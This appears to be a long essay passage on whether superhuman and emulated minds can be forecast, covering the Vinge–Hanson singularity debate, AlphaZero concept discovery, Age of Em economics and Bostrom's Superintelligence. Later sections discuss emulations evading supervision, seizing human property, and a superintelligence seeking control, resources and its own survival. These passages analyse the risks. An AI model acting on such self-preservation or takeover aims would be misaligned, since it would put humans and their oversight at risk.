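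### Horizons that depend on the observer

So far, "we" has meant a fixed group with fixed abilities. Alexander Chislenko, who also commented in 1998, preferred "Concept Horizon" to "Singularity" because a horizon implies an observer. He thought most people had no useful model of how technology and society were developing together, so for them the Singularity had already arrived. The future would confuse them about equally, however clever its inhabitants became.

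Michael Lorrey argued similarly in the email discussion that as people improve their own intelligence, they can also see further ahead, so the horizon keeps moving away and they never reach it. He thought some people were already beyond the horizon as others saw it, since internet users might be incomprehensible to people living without modern technology. Den Otter, another member of the list, objected that all these people belong to one species, whereas superintelligences would be alien.

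The objection to Lorrey's example is fair. People who grow up without computers can learn to use them, which suggests that the obstacle was inexperience. But his main point still holds, because it concerns people who change along with the technology. Sullivan likewise doubted that the people causing the change, and revising their ideas as it went on, would be unable to follow it.

Vinge agreed that "horizon" would better describe the event for a person who became greater than human. He still preferred "singularity" because he thought the human mind was flexible enough to cope with earlier technological horizons, while this change would very likely be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human.

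Vinge's other objection to the word "horizon" was that it suggests the same traveller continues past it. He thought the change from a fertilised egg to a child, for example, was too great for that word, even though one could describe the child as an enhanced embryo. He also expected minds built like distributed systems to complicate the idea of a persistent self, which made it hard for him to see the process as "us" moving along to better things. He conceded that "horizon" usefully implies that change is ongoing.

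Augmented people might remember what it was like to be human and be able to explain the new minds to those who stayed behind. They might do this even if augmentation had made them different people, so the question of identity, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to be augmented, matters less here. Several levels of augmented people could form a chain of interpreters, each explaining the level above to the level below.

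Such a chain of interpreters would lose information at every link. If six interpreters each passed on 80 per cent of what mattered, the last listener would receive about a quarter of it (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). Also, an augmented friend could tell unaugmented people only about minds that already existed.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess offers a direct test of whether people can learn ideas from a system that is better than any human. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that AlphaZero had developed many human chess concepts without learning from human games. This supports Hanson's view, since two very different kinds of mind arrived at some of the same ideas from the same game.

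Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They first fed the network 17,184 positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, and counted how many independent patterns of internal activity each set produced. AlphaZero's games produced more in two late layers. A wider variety of positions in its games could not explain this, because by the same measure the positions themselves varied less than those from human games.

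To find particular concepts, they used the way AlphaZero chooses a move. It explores many possible continuations and prefers one of them. At each step of a continuation, the network's internal activity is a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for a set of weights, most of them zero, that gave a higher total along the preferred continuation than along the rejected ones:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step,

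where v is the list of weights, z⁺ is the activity along the preferred continuation and z⁻ is the activity along a rejected one. The weights then stand for something that AlphaZero's plan increases. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

The researchers kept a concept only if it passed two further tests. First, it had to be teachable, meaning that another AI system without the concept improved after seeing examples of it. Second, it had to contain information that was characteristic of AlphaZero's games and missing from human ones. For each remaining concept, they collected positions in which the best plan used it and turned these into puzzles.

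In one puzzle, White's queen and rooks seem ready to attack a weakened black king. Most players would capture with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the edge of the board and begins moving its pieces to the other side. This plan is slow and relieves the pressure on the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

Four grandmasters tried chess puzzles, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried again. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its choices. Their comments also suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans, which often combined familiar ideas in ways that broke the principles people usually follow.

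This is good evidence that people can learn at least some ideas from a superhuman player, and it counts against the simplest form of the goldfish comparison. Schut and colleagues taught the pupils by example, with little help from language, because they found the concepts hard to name without oversimplifying them. They thought teaching in other fields might require new words.

But the study dropped any concept that was too hard to teach another AI system by example, so it can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The method could also find only concepts that a weighted sum can represent. Schut and colleagues described their human study as preliminary and small. If each player had an even chance of doing better the second time by luck, all four would improve in one trial out of sixteen. Kramnik wasn't a typical pupil, since he had helped write the 2022 study of what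 AlphaZero knows.

The four champions who learned from AlphaZero were also among the people closest to it in ability. A casual player shown the same queen retreat might remember the move but learn nothing that helped in the next position. The limit of what people can understand in AlphaZero's play therefore also depends on the person, and results from four champions show only where that limit is for champions.

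*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) gives more reason for caution. The study examined a different network, which plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts such as control of the centre could be detected with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. So even a network that plays no better than the best humans can represent the game in a way that doesn't match human concepts. Failing to find human concepts in a network doesn't show that people couldn't learn the network's own.

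### Making sense of computer proofs

Mathematics offers harder ideas than chess puzzles, and computers have helped people settle problems that had been open for decades. In 1976, for example, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are always enough to colour a map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. They showed that a smallest map needing five colours, if one existed, would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries. They then used a computer to check that it could contain none of them.

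People planned the proof of the four color theorem, but a computer did so much of the work that nobody could realistically repeat it all by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in which a proof-checking program verified every step. People can therefore have good reason to be sure of a result even though none of them has followed the whole proof.

In another case, a program found the proof itself. In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Mathematicians failed to settle the question for about sixty years. In 1996 a program called EQP, written by William McCune, proved that the three equations are enough.

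EQP's proof was a chain of equations, with no explanation of why anyone would take those steps. Mathematicians then worked through it, and in 1998 Bernd Dahn published a revised version that was easier to follow. The case supports Hanson's expectation that people could come to understand ideas they hadn't found themselves.

But EQP was far from a superhuman mind. It searched very quickly through equations, in the language of human mathematics, to answer a question people had asked, so its proof was probably much easier to follow than the ideas of a mind with its own concepts and questions would be.

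### Explanation afterwards and foresight beforehand

With both AlphaZero and EQP, people gained understanding by studying what the machine had already produced. The grandmasters needed AlphaZero's moves, and Dahn needed EQP's proof. Experts had failed for decades to find that proof, but they could follow it once they had it.

Hanson could be right that people could understand superhuman minds, while Vinge was right that nobody could predict what those minds would think of. Evidence that people learn well when taught does not show that they are good at forecasting, though forecasters can still predict some things without understanding the minds involved, such as who will win a chess game.

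Even an explanation after the event may come too late to be useful. A July 1998 post to the Extropians list argued that people could eventually understand a superintelligence in detail, but that the details might be out of date by then. It compared this to an old processor trying to break codes that a much newer one changes every day. If people need a year to learn what superhuman researchers discover in a month, then after ten years they will have learned the first ten months of discoveries and will be more than nine years behind. They could understand any single discovery they chose to study, but couldn't keep up with the whole field.

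The same post distinguished predicting the future from imagining it. People in 1798 couldn't predict what 1898 would be like, but Benjamin Franklin had already thought of preserving people so that they could be revived later. A forecaster who can imagine what might happen can at least prepare for several possibilities, even without knowing which will come true.

*Incomprehensible Minds*, another post to the list that month, suggested doing this for minds by using existing concepts to imagine a "zoo" of possible minds, then asking when each type could be built, who would want to build it, and which types selection would favour. This would be futile if superhuman minds were incomprehensible, because the analysis would leave out the most important concepts. The post doubted that they are, noting that older researchers complain that each generation reinvents the same concepts under new names.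 That could mean that we have already found most of the important concepts, but it could equally mean that minds like ours keep finding the only ones they can reach.

People have sometimes understood a new kind of machine before anyone built it. Hanson's example in 1998 was the quantum computer, which researchers had learned a great deal about in a few years. Shor was able to find his factoring method when no quantum computer could run it because the equations of quantum mechanics already determined what such a machine could do. Forecasters of emulations' behaviour have a similar but rougher guide, since the people engineers would scan already exist. Nobody has a comparable guide for strongly superhuman minds.

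## Whether social science holds for people who can be copied and altered

Forecasters can use what they know about people to predict emulations only as long as the emulations stay like the people they were scanned from. An emulation society would have strong reasons to change its members, and Hanson and Vinge disagree partly because they have different amounts of change in mind.

### Where the two accounts overlap

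In an email of 16 September 1998, Vinge counted plain uploading as only weak superhumanity because uploaded people would think faster but would not "become much greater within themselves". Even if they lived forever, their original design would limit what they could become. He added that outsiders would still be dealing with a form of superhumanity. His view is compatible with Hanson's as long as nobody changes emulations beyond the limited set of tweaks that Hanson allows in *The Age of Em*.

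The two accounts conflict once someone goes beyond copying minds and making small tweaks. A tweak that makes an emulated lawyer slightly more patient leaves a recognisable lawyer, but a long series of tweaks might not, and her original design would no longer limit her. Merging minds would also be a problem, because Hanson's emulations remain separate people after copying. Better minds built from scratch would end the era he describes and begin the one Vinge called unknowable.

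Hanson has less to say about such minds, but he thinks economics still applies to them. On 14 September 1998 he wrote that the market value of new creatures depends on the labour they supply and the demand for what they produce, and that "smarter" creatures are those whose labour earns more. He claimed much less here than in his book, because he left out what the creatures are like. The claim could be true even if everything he wrote about emulations' friendships and holidays were wrong.

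### What each conclusion rests on

Some of Hanson's conclusions depend almost entirely on scarcity and competition. For example, he expects emulations to make most things locally. Suppose a ship takes two months to carry $100 worth of computer hardware to another continent, in an economy that doubles every month. The owner could instead invest the $100 at home and have $400 by the time the ship arrives, so the hardware is worth sending only if it sells for more than that. The calculation is the same even if the owner doesn't behave like a human or descend from one. A single mind that owned everything would face the same choice, because hardware on a ship can't help to build more hardware. Hanson's argument about wages is less secure, because it holds only if employers compete for workers and workers compete for jobs.

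The shipping example depends on the growth rate. On Econlib, Caplan called monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim" and said something as ordinary as zoning rules could prevent it. He said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the annual growth rate. At that rate, the economy would double about every seven and a half years, the hardware would have to sell for only about $102, and shipping would continue. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that similar obstacles had delayed farming and industry without stopping them, and that his book describes what happens after people overcome such obstacles. That is a fair defence of a conditional forecast, but it gives no reason to think people would overcome the obstacles.

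Other conclusions depend on selection among copies. Hanson expects the thousand most productive clans to earn most of the wages. He also expects emulations to be smart, conscientious, married, religious and early risers, because he thinks such people are more productive. If minds became less like human minds, selection would still favour the copies that did the most work for their cost, so a few clans might still dominate. His predictions about traits are much less reliable. Suppose the yearly wage of the invented contract lawyers has fallen to $10,000, the cost of running one. If a tweak lowers that cost to $9,000 without affecting the work, lenders will fund tweaked copies until the wage is $9,000 too, and every untweaked lawyer will lose $1,000 a year. A forecaster can predict that the tweak will spread without knowing how it changes a lawyer's character.

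The most detailed conclusions depend on human psychology. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, quoted a passage in which Hanson reports that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute and rest restores it by 1 per cent a minute. An hour's work therefore lowers performance by 6 per cent, which takes six minutes of rest to restore, so breaks take up roughly a tenth of the day. Hanson concluded that many emulations' tasks would last about an hour, but this would no longer follow if a single tweak removed fatigue.

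Customs could change even if minds did not. People in 1026 had much the same brains as people today, but very different laws and beliefs. At a thousand times human speed, emulations would live through a thousand years of history in one calendar year. Hanson hopes they would respect ordinary humans' investments throughout, partly because both would rely on the same legal and financial systems. Caplan objected that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance in a calendar year would be about 40 per cent. His figure requires about a hundred generations a year (1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.39). If a generation lasted 25 subjective years, there would be forty generations a year, and the chance would be about 18 per cent, or a third over two calendar years. Hanson answered that he had offered only "a reasonable hope".

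### How human a competitive worker would stay

Alexander recommended the book, but he thought Hanson should have considered further changes to the minds. Hanson already expects that emulations may suppress their sexuality to save time and attention. Alexander suggested that employers could also test changes on thousands of copies and reload any that were damaged, so brain science would advance quickly. They might apply the equivalent of a stimulant to only the parts of the brain that control attention, and leave it on all day. An employer who controlled a worker's reward centre could make the worker want nothing except the task at hand.

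He expected emulations to end up "effectively inhuman". He thought Hanson had made the same mistake as *Star Wars*, which put human pilots in its starfighters because audiences care about people. Vinge had given a similar reason why novelists limit their superhuman characters, but that reason doesn't justify doing the same in a forecast.

Caplan reached a similar result without assuming that minds would be edited. Since employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humans, he asked why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" ones, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Caplan (2016) later argued that most humans wouldn't see emulations as human, so the law wouldn't protect them. Humans would decide whom to copy and under what conditions. An owner could run a few dozen copies under threat of death to find out how well they could work, then demand the same from all the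 others. As the economy grew, kind treatment would cost more and more. He concluded that most emulations would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". In a further post, Caplan (2016) added that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners needn't spend anything on frightening them. He doubts that emulations would be conscious, so he considers this a very good future for humans.

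Hanson gave both critics much the same answer, that human traits help people work. *Alexander on Age of Em* argued that breaks make even motivated workers more productive, that wandering minds notice problems and opportunities, and that people who focus only on their immediate tasks often lose out to those who build relationships. Evolution kept these traits because they were useful, so Hanson thought employers would do better to adapt them than to remove them. He told Caplan that threats of pain seem to work only for routine physical labour, and that nobody motivates the world's most productive people that way. He also pointed out that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, yet we still understand them by comparison with ourselves.

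The lawyers' wages show how useful such traits would have to be. Suppose one emulated lawyer works whenever she is running, and another spends a fifth of her running time on leisure. Each costs $10,000 a year, so a full year of work from the second costs $12,500. She can compete only if leisure makes her working hours at least 25 per cent more productive. Leisure might do that for a human lawyer, but an emulation's employer can get the benefit of leisure for much less money. Alexander described a worker who goes on holiday every day and whose employer makes a thousand copies of her each morning, runs them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of holidays, but at any moment almost all the copies are working. In this case Hanson would be right about the worker's personality, but the hours worked would be close to Alexander's picture.

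Slavery is a separate question from docility. Hanson thinks it possible but not very profitable, because once wages fall to the cost of hardware, a slave earns the owner hardly anything. This is a good argument about the later stages, but early on, when a lawyer still earns $40,000 more than she costs, an owner would have a strong motive to enslave her. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson replied that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would be either murder victims or volunteers who expected decent treatment, though the volunteers could be wrong about how their copies would be treated.

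Supervision would also be hard. Peter McCluskey, one of the commentators in the 1998 exchange, commented on Caplan's post that a human owner who checked on a fast worker once a day would see the worker only once every three or four years, as the worker experiences time. He compared such workers to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. Other emulations could supervise them, but he expected those managers to sympathise with workers like themselves.

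Caplan referred Hanson to research on slavery, and Hanson reviewed it in *The Future of Slavery* without finding support for Caplan's conclusion. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economist Bradley Hansen (2016) judged some of the review's statements simply wrong, so it is not very strong evidence for either side.

The two economists tried to measure how much of the book depends on these assumptions. Caplan had said that at least 90 per cent of its details would be wrong if employers copied robot-like people and enslaved them. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages, which Caplan took from the parts on economics, organisation and sociology. Caplan chose 23 statements and lowered his estimate to 80 per cent. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set four of them aside and counted 12 errors by Caplan's standards among the other 19. Six of the 12 followed from Caplan's view that emulations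 would be robot-like, so by Hanson's count about a third of the 19 statements depended on how human the workers stayed. The sample was small, the two people in dispute marked it themselves, and it left out the chapters on physics, which depend least on psychology.

Hanson also told Alexander that minds in a fully competitive emulation economy "won't be exactly like current ones", and that he wasn't offering long-term assurances. He and his critics therefore agree on the direction of change but not on its speed. I think his critics have the stronger case. Hanson's era lasts one or two thousand subjective years, and emulated brain scientists would have to make little progress in all that time, even though they could experiment on as many copies as they could afford. A commenter under his reply to Alexander pointed out that this research would be lucrative, since anyone who reduced a worker's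 processing needs by 10 per cent could license the change to a whole industry. If the scientists succeeded early, Hanson's description of a human-like period might be accurate for a few months at most.

### When copies act as one

Caplan's docile workers are still separate individuals. Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared aim. He called such a group a superorganism, a word biologists use for ant colonies.

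Much of the advantage comes from saving a worker at their best. People tire, get bored and sleep, so their average output is far below their peak. A superorganism could save an emulation at its peak, start a copy whenever a short job came in, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might raise output severalfold for jobs that take less than about an hour, if the copies didn't object. The group could also put thousands of copies through different kinds of training, keep the best and delete the rest. Where wages barely covered costs, even a modest advantage would let the superorganism outbid self-interested emulations for hardware.

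Some people already hold views that might make deletion acceptable to them if their copies survived. Shulman cited a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned towards, the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. As he noted, the question covered only a person's later selves, but a worker facing deletion would have to care about copies that already exist alongside them. Shulman thought workers might learn to do this, because someone who cares equally about two future copies would want those copies to care about each other.

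In his most alarming example of a war, either of two powers could destroy the other with a first strike, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's own population. Self-interested attackers would each face a 90 per cent chance of death. A superorganism would regard the loss as no worse than an ordinary day's deletions, and it could replace the members as it built new hardware. Game theorists could still analyse this war, but they would be wrong to predict that fear of retaliation would prevent it, because that prediction assumes human attitudes to death.

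In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that emulations could get most of these gains from property, contracts and trade. An emulation could agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy existed, including that the copy would end when it could no longer pay to run. He also observed that evolution and human organisations achieve far more loyalty in small groups than in large ones. A single standard worker would be worse at each job than a copy specialised in it, and what the specialists had learned might be hard to merge.

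Hanson's argument about scale seems stronger than his argument about contracts. Someone who breaks a contract today risks a fine or a bad reputation, but neither would worry a copy with an hour left to live. The owner of the hardware could switch the copy off, but that wouldn't get the job finished. Employers would therefore prefer copies who accepted their end calmly. Hanson concedes some selection of this kind, but doesn't think it would be enough to produce devotion to a superorganism.

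If he is right about scale, economists would mainly have to change what they count as one agent. They have faced a similar question since 1937, when Ronald Coase asked why people work in firms, where they follow instructions, instead of trading with one another. He answered that buying and selling has its own costs, so a firm grows until doing one more task itself would cost as much as buying it from outside. If copies trusted each other more than colleagues do now, their groups would grow larger, and prices would matter mainly between groups. Theories of trade would still apply unless one superorganism absorbed all the others.

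### When the number of people is a choice

People already choose how many children to have, but a child takes years to become a worker, borrower or voter, while a copy of an adult could be all three within minutes. The copy would also start with the original's memories, so it may be unclear whether they count as one person or two.

Suppose an emulation lives for 50 years and makes ten copies every day, each of which works for an hour and ends. A statistician could defensibly count every copy as a person, which gives 182,501 people with an average life of less than three and a half hours. It would be just as defensible to count the copies as parts of one life, as Hanson thinks many emulations would feel they are, which gives one person who lived for about 71 years.

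*Voting.* The LessWrong post *Ideas wanted* asked what happens to "one person, one vote" when people can copy themselves. If 600 people support a policy and 400 oppose it, one opponent could reverse the result by making 201 copies. Replies suggested dividing the original's vote among the copies, or making copies wait to vote, as children do, until they had grown different from the original. Dividing the vote works well at first, but after centuries of separate experience a million quite different people might share one vote. Hanson expects one vote per emulation to work badly. He thinks votes weighted by speed are feasible, although they would require intrusive monitoring. A commenter noted that if money buys speed, such weighting gives the rich more power.

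Copying also weakens a standard argument for majority rule that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If 101 voters each have a 60 per cent chance of judging a question correctly, and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But 101 new copies of one person, with the same information, would not be independent. They would tend to make the same mistakes, so the majority might be right only 60 per cent of the time.

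Suppose an emulation borrows $10,000 and then makes nine copies. If only the original owes the money, she can give her savings to the copies and end herself. If all ten separately owe the full amount, the lender could collect ten times. An existing legal rule, joint and several liability, works better because it lets a lender recover the whole debt from any of the debtors, but only once. This would give copies a reason to watch each other's borrowing, and it fits Hanson's expectation that clans would become units of liability. Welfare payments are harder to fix. If a government guaranteed everyone a minimum income, someone content to live on it could keep making copies until the money ran out. The government could divide one payment among the copies, but if there were a hundred, each share might be too small to keep a copy running.

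*Household demand.* Economists usually ask how a household divides its income among goods. An emulation with $100,000 a year could also divide it among copies of itself, living alone on the full amount or as ten copies with $10,000 each. In 1960 the economist Gary Becker analysed how parents make a similar choice, between having more children and spending more on each. To apply his approach here, an economist would need to know how much a person values an extra self, and there is no record of anyone making that choice. Selection gives a rough long-run answer, because emulations who spend their spare money on copies will come to outnumber those who spend it on holidays. Demand should therefore shift towards whatever copies need. When a reader on Econlib asked what emulations would produce, Hanson listed computers, energy, cooling, structures and communication.

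*Welfare totals.* Economists are on weaker ground when they try to add up how well everyone's life goes. With invented numbers again, suppose that a group of copies has $1,000,000 a year between them and that a life on $5,000 is neither good nor bad. Let the well-being of someone with income c be

u = ln(c / $5,000).

| People | Income each | Well-being each | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
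| 1 | $1,000,000 | 5.3 | 5 |
| 10 | $100,000 | 3.0 | 30 |
| 74 | $13,514 | 1.0 | 74 |
| 166 | $6,024 | 0.2 | 31 |
| 200 | $5,000 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who wanted the highest average welfare would choose one person, and someone who wanted the highest total would choose 74. If each emulation cost $6,000 a year to run, competition would raise the number to 166, with about the same total welfare as ten people on $100,000 each. An economist can calculate every row, but choosing between them is a question for ethics. With a fixed population, economists can often avoid that question by looking for changes that help some people and harm nobody. This test gives little guidance when some of the people exist in only one of the outcomes.

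### What a novelist and an economist would see

On 13 September 1998, Damien Sullivan suggested to the Extropians list that much of what people expected from the Singularity had already happened. Companies in Silicon Valley were constantly merging, splitting and recombining, much as people imagined future minds would. He thought direct links between brains would transform individuals, but the larger process would be one the West already had. He wrote that people dissolving into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities" would count as a Singularity if the term means a level of progress beyond which a science-fiction writer can't imagine stories, even if an economist saw only a modest rise in national output.

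Hanson's remark about how markets judge new creatures was his reply to this email, and he thought Sullivan's approach was right. Sullivan did no calculation to show that the rise would be modest, and Hanson later forecast an enormous one, but the size of the rise doesn't affect the comparison. No character in the soup would last from one chapter to the next, yet an economist could add up what buyers pay without knowing whether the seller is a person, a company or a temporary combination of abilities. *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* even raises the question of whether to call Hanson's book "science fiction without any characters". So Campbell could have been right that nobody could write Vinge's story, even if an economist could make a reasonable forecast of output in the same world.

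Economists still can't do without people entirely. National accounts include a battery bought for home use, but they don't separately count one that a carmaker buys to put in a car, because the car's price already covers it. Alexander imagined an economy in which companies make batteries for trucks that carry materials to other companies, and no person buys a final product. Accountants could record the new trucks and factories as investment, and the total could rise every year. But investment is normally valuable because it eventually produces something that somebody wants. If nobody in Sullivan's soup wanted anything, an economist could still report a modest rise in output, but couldn't say who had gained from it.

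## What each view let analysts say about digital minds

To work out who would gain from a society of new minds, people have to be willing to discuss one, and in 1998 several commentators complained that many people were unwilling. Sandberg noticed that discussions of the Singularity often ended when somebody said that we can't predict anything about the world after it. He compared this to religious believers ending an inquiry with "It is the Will of God". He also thought such talk made people feel helpless, because they came to see the event as all-powerful and inevitable.

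Hanson repeated the comparison. He wrote that the word "unknowable" had become a "mental block" for many clever people interested in the future. He said Vinge's fans regularly rebuked others for attempting the analysis, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans. Bostrom also wrote of a mental block, and blamed people who made unpredictability part of the definition of the Singularity.

All three wanted more analysis than they were getting, and nobody counted the inquiries that people never started. The thirteen commentators were happy to speculate, so calling the subject "unknowable" can't have stopped all inquiry. It would have had the most effect on people who took the word literally and never joined such discussions.

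### Whether there is any reason to steer

Bostrom's objection was more practical. He argued that if we were convinced that nobody could ever know anything about the world after the Singularity, it would be pointless to steer towards a good outcome, because we couldn't tell where our actions would lead.

Suppose engineers can build the first superintelligence using either of two designs. If unpredictability is total, they can't think one more likely to end well than the other, so they shouldn't pay extra for either. But suppose they have a very faint clue that puts the chance of a good outcome at 51 per cent for one design and 50 per cent for the other. If a bad outcome would kill all eight billion people alive, choosing the better design would save 80 million lives in expectation. Vinge's mild claim, that progress would become less understandable, is compatible with such clues, but his strong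 claim, taken literally, rules them out.

Someone who believed the strong claim could still want to prevent the Singularity, because they liked the present world and didn't want to risk it. Bostrom's objection applies to people who expect the Singularity and hope to influence how it turns out.

Vinge told Hanson that he liked to speculate about superhumans, despite his intuition that they were unknowable. He found it fun, and he thought it would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition to superhuman minds was slow. He expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which he thought would be much safer. He could hardly have judged that without knowing something about what would follow.

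He presumably singles out a slow transition because people would have time to act on what they had worked out. But a fast transition gives them a reason to start earlier. If everything important happens in an afternoon, people have to finish any useful thinking beforehand, and the designers have to have built its conclusions into the machine.

Vinge also named specific signs that the Singularity was approaching. He suggested watching how programmers built very large systems. If they kept to deterministic engineering, he would bet on large projects continuing to fail, but if they turned to methods that resembled biology, the Singularity was probably coming. Another sign would be lasting unemployment caused by technology, rather than jobs moving between industries. He also described a disaster in which two states race to build military superintelligence, each convinced that the first to succeed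 will win for good, and take growing risks in the final hours.

### The talk about futures without a Singularity

The charge best fits a talk Vinge gave in February 2007, in the Long Now Foundation's series on long-term thinking. In his notes for the talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) wrote that events after the Singularity are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". He concluded that long-term thinking would be impractical in such a future, "almost by definition". So he talked about futures without a Singularity, although he still considered it the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

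He described three scenarios. In one, countries return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War and eventually destroy civilisation. In another, a smaller and better educated population enjoys thousands of years of peace. In the third, which he found more plausible than the peaceful one, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. The Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), a summary of the talk, reports that he put the peaceful population at around 3 billion and showed a graph covering the next 50,000 years. In his notes, he also wanted any major programme of human spaceflight to aim first at cutting the cost of reaching orbit, then $5,000 to $10,000 a kilogram, by at least a factor of ten.

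In his talk on long-term planning, Vinge therefore gave population figures and launch costs for futures he thought less likely, but said hardly anything about the future he thought most likely. This emphasis was reasonable if planning could help only in futures without a Singularity, but that was in dispute.

Even that night, Vinge didn't quite avoid making predictions past the horizon. He replied "About four hours" when somebody asked how long AI systems would be clever enough to exterminate us but not yet wise enough to keep us around.

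### What belief in a horizon guarded against

People who believed in the horizon did avoid some mistakes, such as trusting a forecast because it was detailed. In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in the coming year. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a break. The second group gave estimates about three times as high because the invasion made the break easier to imagine, even though two events together can't be more probable than either one alone.

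Hanson's book, with its hundreds of details about life among emulations, could affect readers in the same way, even though he gives very low odds that the whole picture is right. Vinge (2005) offered a remedy in *Hardware Trends and Software Futures*, a talk to programmers. He advised them to work out several credible scenarios and watch for signs of each, rather than trust any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", or any single grand projection. They should also accept that some surprises would fall outside all of the scenarios.

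The other mistake was to assume that the new minds would resemble us. A reader in 1998 would have missed very little by refusing to guess how digital workers would spend their free time, because the systems now doing skilled work aren't copies of anyone. Ignoring Hanson's wage argument as well would have been a much bigger loss, since that argument doesn't depend on the workers being human.

Vinge also considered how people might treat digital minds, despite his scepticism about describing their world. In the same talk he warned that speculation about life after the Singularity "naturally goes beyond futurology into fantasy", and compared himself to a tadpole discussing wetlands management. He then mentioned our treatment of animals as a nightmare analogy, and thought it very likely that plenty of unpleasant jobs would remain for minds of about human intelligence. He referred to his story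 "The Cookie Monster", in which customer-support workers discover that they are simulated people whose employer keeps restarting them.

These workers are at most weakly superhuman, so Vinge could write about them without breaking his own rule. The story also suggests that he took the moral problem of copied workers at least as seriously as the economists did.

### What economics opened up and what it left thin

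Writers had discussed copied minds for decades before Hanson's book, but they mostly asked whether a copy would be conscious, or whether you would survive as your copy. Hanson asked how many copies there would be, what they would earn, how fast they would run, and how they would organise firms and cities. These questions can be answered with numbers, and a critic can challenge an answer by changing one assumption and redoing the calculation.

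Critics could reasonably say that this approach neglects moral status, meaning whether the minds matter for their own sake. Hanson left out part of this deliberately. Near the start of *The Age of Em*, he lists the usual questions about emulations, including "Is it conscious?", and sets them aside to ask what social world emulations would live in. He does discuss whether their lives would go well, both at the end of the book and in his 1994 example of a lawyer who agrees to a copy only if she thinks its life would be worth living. But the lawyer assumes that the copy has experiences. If it has none, she is wrong about its life, and nobody could discover this from its work or wages.

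He also says little about redesigned minds. *The Age of Em* has short sections on partial minds and on minds unlike ours, and he warned as early as 1994 that the period after people learned to alter emulations substantially would be especially hard to project. Readers who apply his account of clans to heavily edited minds go further than he did.

Control by a single agent is a more serious gap, because Hanson had an argument for leaving it out. In the 1998 exchange he considered an engineer whose task is to make itself 1 per cent smarter. Suppose the first improvement takes a week, and each later one is equally hard but goes 1 per cent faster because the engineer is now smarter. The total time for endless improvements is then

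1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 101 weeks,

so the engineer becomes infinitely intelligent in about two years. Hanson objected that the task need not stay equally hard. If each improvement is 2 per cent harder than the last, it takes about 1 per cent longer, and the explosion never comes.

He thought experience supported this. Students learn the most valuable ideas first, and more schooling eventually adds less to what they can do. Average IQ scores rose at a steady rate during the twentieth century. Better software had made chip designers far more productive for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, because the design work had become harder too.

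This is decent evidence against assuming an explosion, though none of these students or engineers could rewrite their own brains. It is weaker evidence against control by a single agent, which could come about more slowly, for example if one group won a war or bought up its rivals over ten years. Hanson's account of competing clans would be little help in forecasting what would happen after that.

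### How later writers combined the views

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is mostly about this missing case. He called a world with one dominant decision-maker a "singleton" and examined how a single superintelligence might gain control and what it might then do. He described three ways to predict the aims of such a mind. If its designers can give it a particular goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal. If engineers copied it from a human, it may inherit human motives. And whatever its final goal, it will probably want things that are useful for reaching it, such as resources and its own survival.

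The idea of inherited motives is the assumption behind Hanson's emulations. The other two ideas develop what Bostrom wrote in 1998, when he expected to predict some things from values and others from rational self-interest. So the book relies mainly on the view that some features can be predicted and others can't, with Hanson's approach as a special case.

Bostrom used economics more directly in a chapter on "multipolar" outcomes, in which many agents compete. He compared human workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s because tractors and cars did their work more cheaply. He also took the argument about copying further than Hanson had. If competition favours whatever does the most work for its cost, and consciousness turns out not to help, a very rich economy might contain nobody who experiences anything.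 He called this a "Disneyland without children". Bostrom thus addressed the question of consciousness, which Hanson had set aside, but he could offer no evidence about whether consciousness helps.

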